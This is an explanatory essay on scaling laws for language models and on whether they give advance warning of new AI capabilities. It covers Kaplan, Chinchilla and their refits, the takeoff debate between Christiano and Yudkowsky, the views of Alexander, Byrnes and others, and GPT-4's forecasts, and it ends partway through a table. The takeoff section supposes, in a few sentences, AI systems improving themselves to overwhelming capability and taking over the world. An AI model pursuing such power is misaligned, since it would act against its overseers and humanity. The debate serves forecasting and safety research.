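# Scaling laws as advance warning of AI capabilities, and whether other approaches to AI have them

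## What a scaling law is and what counts as advance warning

In machine learning, a scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a system's performance to its size, the amount of data it was trained on and the amount of computation used to train it. The best-known scaling laws describe language models, the systems behind chatbots. Developers use them to decide how large a model to build before paying to train it.

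Such a formula covers both small, cheap training runs and large, expensive ones, so it might also give advance warning. If performance follows a known curve, people might foresee a dangerous or disruptive ability some time before anyone builds a system that has it. How well this works depends on what the formulas for language models predict, and on whether other kinds of AI, such as the agents that play Go and chess, have comparable formulas.

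### Loss, parameters, data and compute

A language model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its loss is the average error in those predictions over a large body of text, so lower is better. The error at each position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, measured in units called nats. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0. A loss of 2 nats corresponds to a typical probability of about 13.5% for the right token.

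Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. Researchers measure training data in tokens and training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications that the hardware performs. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so a model with N parameters trained on D tokens needs about 6 × N × D FLOP.

A power law is a relation in which multiplying the input by a fixed factor multiplies the output by a fixed factor. If y = a·x^(−k), then log y = log a − k·log x. On logarithmic axes, where each step multiplies by ten, this is a straight line with slope −k, which anyone can extend with a ruler. The exponent k determines how much y falls when x is multiplied by a given factor. If y is the loss, x is the compute and k = 0.05, ten times the compute lowers the loss by 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million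 times the compute.

### How researchers found the laws

Theorists had long expected error to fall as a power of the amount of data, usually with an exponent of 0.5 or 1. Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu measured this relationship in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). They trained models for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on subsets of each dataset, starting at around a thousandth of the whole and roughly doubling the size each time. The experiments took about 50 years of processor time. Error fell as a power of the amount of data in all four fields, but much more slowly than theory had suggested, with exponents between 0.07 and 0.35. Better architectures lowered the error without changing the exponent.

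Two details in their image results matter for advance warning. With fewer than about 25 training pictures per category, the models did no better than guessing, so there was no trend yet to extrapolate. The slope also depended on how the guesses were scored. The exponent was 0.31 when only the model's first guess counted, and 0.49 when it was enough for any of its first five to be correct.

*A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) objected that studies of this kind showed that a power law existed but didn't let anyone predict how a specified model would perform. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI supplied formulas for such predictions for language in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained models of 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and fitted the loss separately to parameters, data and compute. The exponent for compute was 0.050,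 the case worked above, and the relation held over eight orders of magnitude. Making a model deep and narrow or shallow and wide hardly affected the loss. They concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should spend most of it on a larger model and add comparatively little data. Much of the field followed this advice. GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) and DeepMind's Gopher (280 billion) each trained on about 300 billion tokens.

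About two years after Kaplan's team published, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) concluded from over 400 training runs that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. Both teams had found clean lines, but their advice to developers conflicted. The DeepMind team tested its advice by building Chinchilla, which had a quarter of Gopher's parameters, more than four times its data and the same compute, and it beat Gopher on nearly every task they tried. They attributed part of the disagreement to Kaplan's team having used one learning-rate schedule (the plan by which training steps shrink over time) for all runs, which made training on less data look worse than it was. Other researchers later found that the choice of which parameters to count also contributed.

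Kaplan and colleagues admitted that without an accepted theory it was hard to know when to trust their laws, and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still describes the reason for the power law as unclear. Two of the 2020 equations also cross at roughly 10,000 petaflop/s-days, or 9 × 10²³ FLOP, and contradict each other beyond that point. The team thought the crossing was many orders of magnitude away, though their estimate of it was uncertain by a factor of ten either way. Gopher's training compute, 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, was already close to it.

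### The Chinchilla formula, with an example

Hoffmann and colleagues described the final loss as a sum of three terms:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The first term, E, is the irreducible loss, which even an ideal predictor would have because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the penalty for limited model size, and the third is the penalty for limited training. The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

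Those constants were faulty. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the training runs from the colours and positions of dots in a published figure, and the formula fitted these runs badly with the published constants. One cause was rounding 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The other, which the original team confirmed, was a fitting program that stopped too early. Even unrounded, the original constants imply that the best ratio for a given amount of compute is about 70 training tokens per parameter, but Chinchilla used 20. The refit gives E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, which is consistent with a ratio of 20.

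Here is the refitted formula at Chinchilla's size and at ten times its compute, with parameters and data each multiplied by the square root of ten.

| | Chinchilla | Ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute (6ND) | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Parameters | 70 billion | 221 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.4 trillion | 4.4 trillion |
| Irreducible term | 1.817 | 1.817 |
| Model-size term | 0.081 | 0.055 |
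| Data term | 0.075 | 0.049 |
| Predicted loss (nats) | 1.974 | 1.921 |

Ten times the compute lowers the predicted loss by 0.053 nats, less than 3%. The part above the floor shrinks by a third, from 0.157 to 0.104, but the floor of 1.82 doesn't change. On logarithmic axes, the total loss therefore curves towards 1.82, and only the part above the floor forms a straight line. The typical probability the model gives the right token rises from 13.9% to 14.6%, and under this formula no model of any size could exceed 16.2% on the same kind of text.

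Nobody has measured that floor directly, though. It is one of the fitted constants, and the two fits' estimates of it differ by 0.12 nats, more than twice the reduction in loss from the tenfold increase. With its unrounded constants, the original fit predicts a loss of 1.921 for Chinchilla itself. The refit, which draws on largely the same runs, predicts that loss only at ten times the compute.

The advice on how to divide a compute budget has held up better than the formula's constants. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) noticed that the parameter counts in the 2022 paper were ambiguous by up to 15.2%. They refitted the formula under three readings of the counts and got about 20 tokens per parameter each time. They then distorted the counts on purpose. Multiplying every count by a constant changed the ratio but did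 not make it vary with compute, while adding a constant, or inflating the counts of small models relative to large ones, did. The refits are good evidence that the advice does not depend on which reading is correct. But they reuse the 2022 runs, so they do not test the formula at larger scales.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the recipe of 20 tokens per parameter minimises only the training loss for a fixed training budget. Developers who want a small model that is cheap to run use far more tokens per parameter, and Meta used about 1,875 for Llama 3 8B. An observer who knows only a model's training compute therefore cannot use the best-case curve to determine its loss.

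### Fitting small and predicting large

To use a scaling law, researchers train a set of small models, fit a formula to the results, and extend it to a larger budget. Then someone trains the large model and compares its result with the prediction. For one of their three methods, Hoffmann and colleagues chose nine compute budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP and trained models of many sizes at each. At every budget, one size had the lowest loss, and both smaller and larger models did worse. They fitted a line through these best sizes and extended it to Gopher's compute budget, where the predicted best size was much smaller than Gopher's. Using all three methods, the team estimated that the optimum was between 40 and 70 billion parameters, and they built the 70-billion version.

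The extrapolation range is the compute of the run being predicted divided by the compute of the largest run in the fit. In the Chinchilla test it was about 190. A law that has worked over a range of 190 deserves some trust over that range and rather less over 10,000. The Chinchilla paper also acknowledges that its test was limited, with only two comparable large runs and none at intermediate scales. Its data curved slightly, so lines fitted to the smallest third of the points and to the largest third gave different predictions.

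Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, examined how much of this depends on the care taken with the small runs. They fitted a law to models of 4 to 34 million parameters, checked it on somewhat larger ones and tested it at 268 million, a roughly 60-fold range in compute. The result depended on how many combinations of training settings (learning rate and the like) they tried at each size. No law was visible with 4, and an accurate one emerged only with 256. Even with good tuning, laws fitted to independent samples of 128 runs agreed near the data but diverged when extended, because a forecast far from the data depends mainly on the irreducible term, which small runs estimate poorly.

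### Systems that learn by acting

The models discussed so far learn to predict a fixed body of text. In reinforcement learning, the system, usually called an agent, instead takes actions in an environment such as a game or simulation and receives rewards according to the outcome. Training makes the actions that led to reward more likely. Because the agent's own behaviour generates its data, a weak agent and a strong one learn from different experiences. Performance is often measured by mean episode return, the average total reward per run through the environment.

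Self-play is reinforcement learning in which the opponent is a copy of the agent, often an earlier version. The opponent improves as the agent does, and training needs no record of human games.

For two-player games, researchers usually report strength in Elo, a rating scale that comes from chess. Only differences between ratings matter, so an Elo figure means little unless you know which other players were rated. A player rated d points above its opponent has an expected score per game of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half. This gives 76% for a lead of 200 points and 91% for 400. Elo has no equivalent of the irreducible term. But it measures winning, which is the ability people care about in a game, whereas loss on text has no such direct meaning.

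### What a warning has to contain

A useful warning specifies which capability will appear, at what level of compute and when, and it reaches someone who can act on it. Even an accurate forecast of loss does not specify the capability, the compute at which it will appear or the date. The warning time runs from when observers could justifiably expect the capability to when it exists.

A scaling law predicts a model's loss without identifying the capabilities that come with it. A predicted fall from 1.97 to 1.92 nats does not show whether the model will be able to write software or plan a cyberattack. Kaplan and colleagues compared this to the smooth growth of an economy, which gives no indication of the technologies behind it. Some researchers report emergent abilities, which appear in larger models and could not have been predicted from the scores of smaller ones, though researchers disagree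 about how real that pattern is.

The formula also doesn't give the compute at which a capability arrives. It predicts only loss, so a forecaster needs a second relation, from loss to skill, which has its own errors. Gopher and Chinchilla used the same compute, but on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Gopher scored 60.0% and Chinchilla 67.6%. In college mathematics, Chinchilla did worse, scoring 32% to Gopher's 37%. A forecaster who tracked only compute would have expected no change in either score.

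The date also has to come from a judgement made outside the scaling law, about when some developer will spend the money and what it will discover in the meantime. In 2021, 73 competitive forecasters predicted, on average, that the best MMLU score in June 2023 would be 63.4%. Chinchilla passed that figure in March 2022, fifteen months early.

The people who pay for the small training runs see the forecast first. DeepMind's researchers knew what their fitted lines implied before they trained Chinchilla. Everyone else learned about the lines and the finished model from the same paper, so they had no advance warning.

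## Three views of what scaling laws can tell us in advance

People hold three broad views on whether scaling laws can give useful warning of new capabilities, based on different assumptions that go beyond the curves. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano and the blogger Scott Alexander expect AI to improve smoothly enough for outsiders to extrapolate, even if the underlying method changes. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, and the philosophers Bruce Rushing and Javier Gomez-Lavin, accept that loss is predictable but deny that anyone can infer from it which abilities are coming. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, thinks the curves are specific to language models and will be irrelevant to whatever replaces them.

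### Christiano's case for smooth progress

Christiano set out his position in a 2018 essay on "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from being one technology among many to determining the world's future. He expected a four-year doubling of world output to finish before the first one-year doubling began. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, expected no such slower doubling first. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated this in an online chat, and Yudkowsky's research institute, MIRI (2021), published the transcript that November.

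Christiano claimed that a model gets more useful "in a pretty smooth way" with each doubling or each year of research. On this view, how much a new system surprises people depends on when somebody builds the first version. If they build it while it is still nearly useless, everyone can watch it become important, and he thought this was what usually happened. His example was Codex, OpenAI's then-new code-writing model. He thought the first demonstration was too weak to be worth much, and he guessed that revenue would start below $10 million a year and double annually.

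He expected this because weaker systems would be profitable to build. If some sum were enough to train a system that could take over the world, half that sum would almost certainly have been enough six months earlier to train one that could transform the world but not take it over. The owner of that weaker system would have collected six months of enormous profits, so as long as people are looking for such opportunities, somebody will build it first.

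A week later Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, joined the argument between Christiano and Yudkowsky. Christiano asked how long any given AI would need to improve itself to overwhelming capability, and guessed that this time halves every year. At that rate, going from a system that needs two years to one that needs two hours would take about 13 halvings, or 13 years. The slower system would have reached overwhelming capability long before the faster one existed. Yudkowsky agreed that the slower system would come first, but not that it would come more than two years earlier. If the gap were shorter than that, the faster system would overtake it.

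None of this depends on language models. Christiano allowed that a new method could produce a jump if it was improving faster than the leading one. But he bet that people would build such a system when it was still slightly worse than its predecessor, so they would see it catch up and overtake.

### Yudkowsky's objections

Yudkowsky accepted that powerful systems have precursors but denied that the precursors have proportionate effects. He gave the example of a nuclear pile, where the reaction dies out if each fission causes 0.999 further fissions and runs away if each causes 1.001. Similarly, chimpanzees have most of the machinery of the human brain but far less than a tenth of the human impact. Christiano had answered the chimpanzee example in his essay. He argued that evolution was not selecting for usefulness but AI developers are, and that quantities people try to improve tend to improve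 steadily. Yudkowsky thought this explained away the one clear data point on how intelligence scales and offered only an intuition instead.

In the exchange most relevant to scaling laws, Christiano asked whether curves of loss against model size would look distinctive once a model hit what Yudkowsky called the core of generality. Yudkowsky asked whether transformers, the network design behind today's language models, had made such curves jump. Christiano said they had not really done so, though he was thinking of only one graph, and transformers had arrived before researchers began testing models on the tasks where transformers help most. Yudkowsky replied that a world-ending technology could begin in much the same way, with no big jump on existing tasks but much faster scaling on some that were not yet popular. This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on smooth curves, because those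 curves cover only the tasks that researchers have chosen to plot.

Go was a difficult case for Christiano. He estimated that Go programs had been gaining about 200 Elo a year, and that DeepMind's best self-play system was about 3,200 points above the leading program of 2012, which amounts to 16 years of progress in roughly five. After allowing for better hardware and for the way self-play inflates ratings, he still put the system about ten years ahead of the trend. He thought one large laboratory could get so far ahead because very few people had been spending money on Go. He expected AI in general to go differently because people were already investing so much in it. In a later exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky offered EfficientZero as a counterexample from a field where DeepMind had made a substantial effort. EfficientZero, a reinforcement-learning agent, had reportedly learned Atari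 games from only 100,000 frames of play.

So smooth progress depends on steady investment. Christiano said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if research spending went from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year. Yudkowsky thought investment was rarely that steady. He argued that inventors often make breakthroughs in neglected parts of rich fields, as the Wright brothers did, and that somebody might spend a billion dollars on the decisive approach before anyone else had spent a hundred million.

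The two also disagreed about whether Codex had arrived suddenly. Yudkowsky compared it with coding assistants that companies had already released, and said he was excluding earlier prototypes inside OpenAI. Christiano thought that usefulness would rise smoothly, but that the size of the steps would depend on arbitrary decisions about when to release a product. Progress can therefore be smooth inside a laboratory even when people outside it see sudden improvements.

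Yudkowsky and Christiano tried and failed to settle the matter with a bet. Their predictions differ only from shortly before the time Yudkowsky expects the world to end, and until then both tend to extrapolate straight lines. Smooth trends are therefore weaker evidence for Christiano's view than they seem, since Yudkowsky would have predicted many of them too.

### Alexander's estimate for the next paradigm

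Alexander applied similar reasoning to new methods in May 2026. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, he argued that a new paradigm, meaning a family of AI systems built on a different basic method, might not take long to develop. He was answering people who believe that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a human can) must be far away because language models can never become AGI and a new paradigm is needed.

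He used Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue to last. Transformers were nine years old, so he expected something equally revolutionary in about nine more years. Deep learning was sixteen years old, so he expected an advance on that scale in about sixteen more. He also gave a 25% chance of an advance comparable to transformers within three years, and a 25% chance of one comparable to deep learning within five. These figures fit the simplest form of the law, in which the probability of still having no successor after t more years is T/(T + t), where T is the age so far. A 25% chance of a successor means setting that probability to 0.75, which gives t = T/3. Here is the same formula applied to four landmarks on Alexander's list.

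| Landmark | Age in 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought (2024) | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 59 years | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

The answer depends heavily on how big the missing idea is. If it is about the size of chain of thought, which has a model work through a problem in steps before answering, it could easily arrive within a year. If it is as basic as the multi-layer network, there is a one-in-four chance that it arrives within 20 years. Alexander used the two middle rows because they match what prominent sceptics say. Yann LeCun thinks AGI may come from deep learning without language models, and Gary Marcus wants to combine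 deep learning with something else. Alexander also regarded his figures as upper bounds, because the number of AI researchers is growing fast and AI may soon contribute to the research.

This is a reasonably good answer to the claim that AGI must be far off. A 25% chance within five years is too high to ignore, even with a long tail of later arrival dates.

But Alexander also concluded that a new paradigm would most likely start "wherever LLMs stop working, going at the same rate". Lindy's law can't support this, because it gives a date and can't be used to predict how good the new system will be or how fast it will improve. Alexander relied on a separate argument that laboratories won't risk anything else while scaling language models still produces results. If scaling stalls, he argued, they will spend a few confused months trying proposals they already have, and then scaling will resume.

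The claim about the starting point is plausible. Nobody will abandon a language model for something worse, so the first new system that matters commercially should be about as good as the language model it replaces.

The claim about the rate is weaker, because the rate depends on how much compute the new method needs when it catches up. If it needs all the laboratory's compute, going further means buying more hardware, and progress might well continue at the old pace. If it needs only a thousandth, the laboratory can scale it up a thousandfold on machines it already owns. Alexander pointed out that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT were spent scaling up, and that a paradigm invented in 2030 could skip this stage. He was arguing that a new paradigm need not cause a delay, but his point also means that the new paradigm could improve much faster than language models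 did.

Christiano's theory also fits poorly with how Alexander expects laboratories to behave. Christiano expects smooth progress where people are already investing in every promising path, while Alexander expects laboratories to leave other paths alone until they need them. When they do need one, a neglected method would suddenly receive a large laboratory's budget. Christiano thought this had happened in Go, where the result was ten years ahead of the trend.

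### Predictable loss and unpredictable abilities

Narayanan and Kapoor objected to extrapolation even within the present paradigm in "AI scaling myths", a June 2024 essay on their site AI as Normal Technology. They agreed that language models improve with striking regularity as developers scale them up, but the improvement is in perplexity, the exponential of the loss. Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.974 nats is a perplexity of 7.2, about as much uncertainty as a choice among seven equally likely tokens. Users care about new abilities rather than perplexity, and for those abilities Narayanan and Kapoor saw "no empirical regularity that gives us confidence that this will continue indefinitely".

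They also thought it might stop, because they suspected that language models mostly learn tasks represented in their training data. If so, more data eventually stops helping, because it contains no new kinds of task. Their evidence was that language models did badly on benchmarks of unfamiliar tasks. This part of their case has weakened most, since newer models do much better on such benchmarks.

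Their point about trends is more durable. Processor clock speeds stopped rising in the 2000s because manufacturers decided that more speed was too expensive and mostly pointless. Aircraft speeds levelled off in the 1970s, largely because buyers preferred fuel efficiency. Nobody could have predicted these commercial decisions from the earlier data. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that language models might have a couple of orders of magnitude of scaling left, or none.

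Six months later, Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor described in *Is AI progress slowing down?* how quickly opinion had changed. Until about a month earlier, most of the industry had believed that model scaling would continue for the foreseeable future. Then three news organisations reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had run into problems with their next models. Outsiders learned of these problems from journalists, not from any published scaling curve.

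Narayanan and Kapoor added that AI researchers have a terrible record of predicting how far the current paradigm will go, what will replace it and when. A reader commenting on their site, then called AI Snake Oil, replied that for ten years the errors had mostly been underestimates. Forecasters made this error when they predicted progress on MMLU. Unpredictability is little reason for reassurance, because if nobody can tell when new abilities will stop arriving, a dangerous one could also come at a time nobody predicted.

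The essay acknowledges in a footnote that emergent abilities would become predictable if someone found a measure of them that changed smoothly. The authors thought such measures were hard to find, especially for tasks that combine several skills.

### Why one scaling hypothesis is testable and the other is not

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, treated the same gap as a problem of scientific method. They distinguished two forms of the scaling hypothesis. In the weak form, a model's loss falls as a power of the compute used to train it. This form is falsifiable because anyone with the money can train a larger model and check whether its loss lies on the curve.

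They said that a loss curve that went flat would refute the weak hypothesis. But the irreducible term makes the total loss flatten even if the hypothesis is true, so a disappointing run might only show that someone had estimated that term badly.

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin considered the weak hypothesis uninteresting. People invest in scaling because they think lower loss makes models more capable, and without that link few would care whether the power law held.

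According to the strong hypothesis, new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as loss falls. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin called this hypothesis unfalsifiable because they took "emergent" to mean both sharp and unpredictable. The hypothesis doesn't specify which abilities will appear or at what scale, so its supporters can count any new ability in a larger model as confirmation, and if none appears, they can say it will come with the next model.

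A testable version would have to name the ability and the scale beforehand. According to the paper, two gaps in knowledge prevented this.

One view is theoretical. Many researchers believe that a model can predict text well only by building an internal simulation of whatever produced the text, which Rushing and Gomez-Lavin called the compression hypothesis. There is some support for this from a model trained on the board game Othello, which built an internal representation of the board and used it to choose moves. But the hypothesis doesn't connect any particular skill with a particular level of loss.

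The other gap is in measurement. Intelligence tests work on humans because people who do well on one kind of task tend to do well on others, which suggests that the tests measure something real. Commentators had credited GPT-4 with an IQ of 150 and Claude 3 with 100, but the models' results lacked this pattern, and the two philosophers regarded the scores as effectively meaningless.

Their argument is sound, but it shows only that the strong hypothesis is untestable, because that hypothesis includes unpredictability in its definition. Christiano, for one, would not accept the word "unexpectedly" in it. A prediction that a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP will pass a given programming test can turn out false, and Rushing and Gomez-Lavin recommended that researchers register their hypotheses in advance. Whether such predictions succeed is an empirical question, and part of the dispute about emergence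 is how much of the apparent suddenness comes from the way researchers score the tests.

### Byrnes's case that the curves belong to one paradigm

Byrnes argued in 2025 that superintelligence will probably come from a small group working on a new paradigm, with almost no warning. He uses "superintelligence" to mean AI that figures things out much better and faster than humans in essentially every field.

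1. A much better learning method exists, because the human brain uses one. Byrnes regards the cortex as a roughly uniform learning system that starts out untrained and can master language, engineering and science. Its design has to fit into a genome of about 25,000 genes, which also has to specify the rest of the body. He infers that intelligence has a fairly simple core, which nobody has yet discovered.
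2. Language models lack this core, and no amount of scaling or further training will turn them into superintelligence. Byrnes stated this as his belief and did not argue for it there.
3. The new method will have its own relation between compute and performance. Kaplan and colleagues had already found that transformers and an older network design, the LSTM, follow different curves. Byrnes guessed that one gaming graphics card would be enough to train a human-level system from scratch, with a thousandth of the compute that went into GPT-4. That would be about 2 × 10²² FLOP, or one thirtieth of what DeepMind spent on Gopher.
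4. Once the new method does anything that looks impressive and relevant to AGI, very little work will remain. He put it at 0 to 30 person-years of research. By his account, the scenario AI 2027 allows millions of person-years for the same gap.
5. The new paradigm would therefore go from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence in two years at most. A single training run might be the first to pass both marks.

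The fourth step rests on a contrast with language models, which became useful early because imitating human text gave them a great deal of human knowledge at once. Byrnes expects a brain-like system to learn without such imitation, so it would have to overcome most of the difficulties before it could use language or contribute to research. Any obstacle that could keep it from superintelligence would probably also keep it from getting that far. He compared it to AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play program for board games, which he said took a lot of work to bring to the level of a skilled human and very little more to take far beyond it.

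Byrnes also expects the new paradigm to attract little attention or money until it can do things that language models can't, so it would stay obscure for longer as language models improve. Alexander started from a similar premise, that laboratories will ignore other methods while language models keep improving, but concluded that the successor would continue the trend. They disagree about how much compute the successor will need when it catches up. If Byrnes's guess is right, any large laboratory could immediately give it thousands of times more compute than that.

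This argument holds even if the new method has a scaling law. Its progress could be regular and still come as a surprise, because only a few researchers running small experiments would have any data. Even they might have no trend to extend, because a method that has to learn everything from scratch may start out no better than guessing, as the image models of Hestness and colleagues did when trained on too few pictures.

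One objection is that somebody would already have found such a profitable method. Byrnes conceded that technologies with huge profit potential rarely appear many years after they become possible. He gave a few exceptions, including Bitcoin and wheeled suitcases, and argued that the brain is stronger evidence than any of them that important ideas about learning remain undiscovered.

### Greenblatt's reply and Byrnes's answer

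Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, replied mainly that somebody will have a worse version of a new paradigm before anyone has the complete one. Developers might combine the worse version with language models, and its effects would then partly merge into existing trends. Greenblatt did not defend language models as the route to superintelligence, and said his view didn't depend on this. He also doubted that a simple idea implies a short project. A 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, he said, but researchers took many years to develop such models.

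Byrnes had challenged people who expect a smooth takeoff to name a bottleneck that would keep the new method short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work, even after it could do impressive things. Greenblatt answered that the bottleneck would be efficiency. Early versions might need a thousand times more compute than a human brain uses in a lifetime, and closing that gap would take a while. He expected somebody with a huge cluster to use the inefficient version to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

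He also disputed the comparison with AlphaZero. Programs took many years to pass through the human range in chess and Go. Greenblatt estimated that going from the level of a skilled Go player, two standard deviations above the median, to far beyond the best human takes 30 to 300 times more compute. For AI in general, he expected slower gains, of about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase in compute when systems match top humans. At that rate, covering the same distance of 5.5 standard deviations would take nearly 40,000 times more compute.

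Byrnes did not think imitation would help. He imagined giving a person a module that made her repeat whatever she heard others say in the same situation, and thought it would hinder her understanding. He said a system that relied on imitation would probably end up no better than a language model, and so would not contradict his estimate, which covers only the stretch between doing impressive things that language models can't do and superintelligence.

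He suggested an analogy with Go in which language models correspond to the programs that came before AlphaGo, and the new paradigm to AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt replied that language models would then automate a good deal of human work before the new paradigm overtook them. Overtaking them would take a year or two and vast computational resources, far more than a small group with a few graphics cards would have.

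When Byrnes asked for a list of what had made language models more efficient since 2019, Greenblatt said the information was largely proprietary.

Greenblatt's point about large clusters is the strongest objection, because it assumes only that people will spend heavily on an inefficient method once it pays. But someone with a large cluster would have to recognise the method's promise early, and Byrnes expects that they won't. Byrnes limits his claim to development beyond language models, which makes it hard to test in the meantime, since any gradual improvement in a hybrid system falls outside it. His central figures are also guesses, as he acknowledges. He puts the arrival of the new paradigm at probably 5 to 25 years away.

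### The disputed points

Most of the disagreement comes down to four questions.

- Does lower loss translate into abilities that people can predict? Christiano expects usefulness to rise about as steadily as the models improve, and Narayanan and Kapoor see no law connecting the two. Forecasts that named an ability and a scale before training, and turned out right, would count for Christiano. Byrnes could accept either answer for language models without changing his mind about their successor.
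- Can outsiders see the inputs? To apply a law, they need to know how much compute and data a developer used and how efficient its methods are. By 2024 leading developers had stopped revealing the size of their models, and Narayanan and Kapoor had to estimate it from prices. Byrnes expects the decisive work to need perhaps ten data-centre chips, which would be almost impossible to track.
- Do other paradigms obey scaling laws at all? Christiano and Alexander need progress to stay fairly regular when the method changes. Byrnes needs only the curves to differ. Narayanan and Kapoor expect large gains from self-play to be the exception, because few domains are as self-contained as Go. Measurements on game-playing agents and other systems bear directly on this question.
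- Would anyone know the law in time? Christiano expects heavy investment to bring the necessary small experiments about. If Byrnes is right about the last two years, researchers could fit an accurate law to the new paradigm and still publish it after the capability exists.

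## Whether predictable loss makes capabilities predictable

Developers know how much compute and data went into each of their models, and they can train a series of models in the same way. Their experiments are therefore the fairest test of whether anyone can forecast a larger model's abilities from smaller ones. If their forecasts fail, outsiders with less information are unlikely to do better.

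### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two forecasts that the company made from smaller models, one of GPT-4's loss and one of its skill at programming.

To predict GPT-4's loss, OpenAI fitted a power law plus a constant, L(C) = aC^b + c, where C is training compute and c is the irreducible loss. The models used in the fit were trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training run started, without using any of the run's early results. It measured loss on internal code that was not in the training data. GPT-4's final loss was very close to the forecast, and the extrapolation range was about 50 times as large as in the Chinchilla test.

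The programming forecast used HumanEval, a set of problems that each ask for a short Python function. OpenAI worked with the pass rate, which is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed. It found that the average of the negative logarithm of the pass rate fell roughly as a power of compute:

−average(log pass rate) = α·C^(−k)

Suppose a small model typically passes 5% of the time. The negative logarithm of its pass rate is then 3.0. If each tenfold increase in compute lowers that figure by a quarter, three such increases bring it to 1.26, a pass rate of 28%. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI did extrapolate over a factor of 1,000 in compute. It registered its forecasts before training finished, using only information it had before training began.

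OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems. If a small model fails a problem on every attempt, nobody can estimate its pass rate on that problem, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. OpenAI sorted the remaining problems into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. It plotted the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. It reported that the other forecasts were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems. The report gives no error figures.

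The omission matters for advance warning because the hardest problems would have shown whether OpenAI could foresee an ability that its small models lacked. OpenAI predicted only how much a weak ability would improve. This fits Christiano's expectation that people will see a poor version of an ability before a good one. A developer who samples thousands of attempts may see the poor version early.

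OpenAI also described a task on which a forecast from smaller models would have failed. In Hindsight Neglect, an entry in a contest for tasks on which larger models do worse, the model has to judge whether someone was right to take a bet. A bet with a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $50 is a bad one, even if the person happens to win. The worked examples in the prompt are correct but misleading, because in all of them the good bets win and the bad bets lose. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, models started near chance on this task and fell below it at around 10²² FLOP. Extending that trend would have predicted an even lower score for GPT-4, but GPT-4 reversed it.

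The GPT-4 Technical Report gives no advance forecast for the simulated bar exam, where GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers and its predecessor GPT-3.5 around the bottom 10%. Outsiders could not have made one from the same curves either, because OpenAI kept the model's size, data and training compute secret. The company said it planned to register predictions for various capabilities before future large training runs, and hoped other developers would do the same.

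### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

A year earlier, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic had argued in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) that as models grow, their loss falls smoothly but they also gain surprising abilities. One example was three-digit addition. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right, while the 13-billion-parameter model got 8% and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80%. A series of program-writing models from Google barely improved as their size increased a hundredfold, then went from solving 6% of problems to 13% when the size doubled.

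Ganguli and colleagues compared predicting loss and capabilities to predicting the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than single days. The loss is an average over all the text, and any one task is a tiny part of that, so a model's score on the task can change quickly while the loss hardly changes.

They also pointed out that a language model accepts any input, so it may have abilities that nobody discovers until somebody asks for them. The game AI Dungeon used a version of GPT-3 adapted for fantasy role-playing, but players found they could get it to discuss any topic with the right inputs. Curves can't solve this problem because a forecaster can only extrapolate scores on tests that exist, which was also Yudkowsky's complaint about the curves that Christiano relied on.

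*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of examples of emergent abilities and gave the term its usual definition. On a graph, the score for such an ability stays near chance up to some scale and then rises well above it. Here are some of the scales the paper lists for that rise.

| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
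| Adding 8-digit numbers with written intermediate steps | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |
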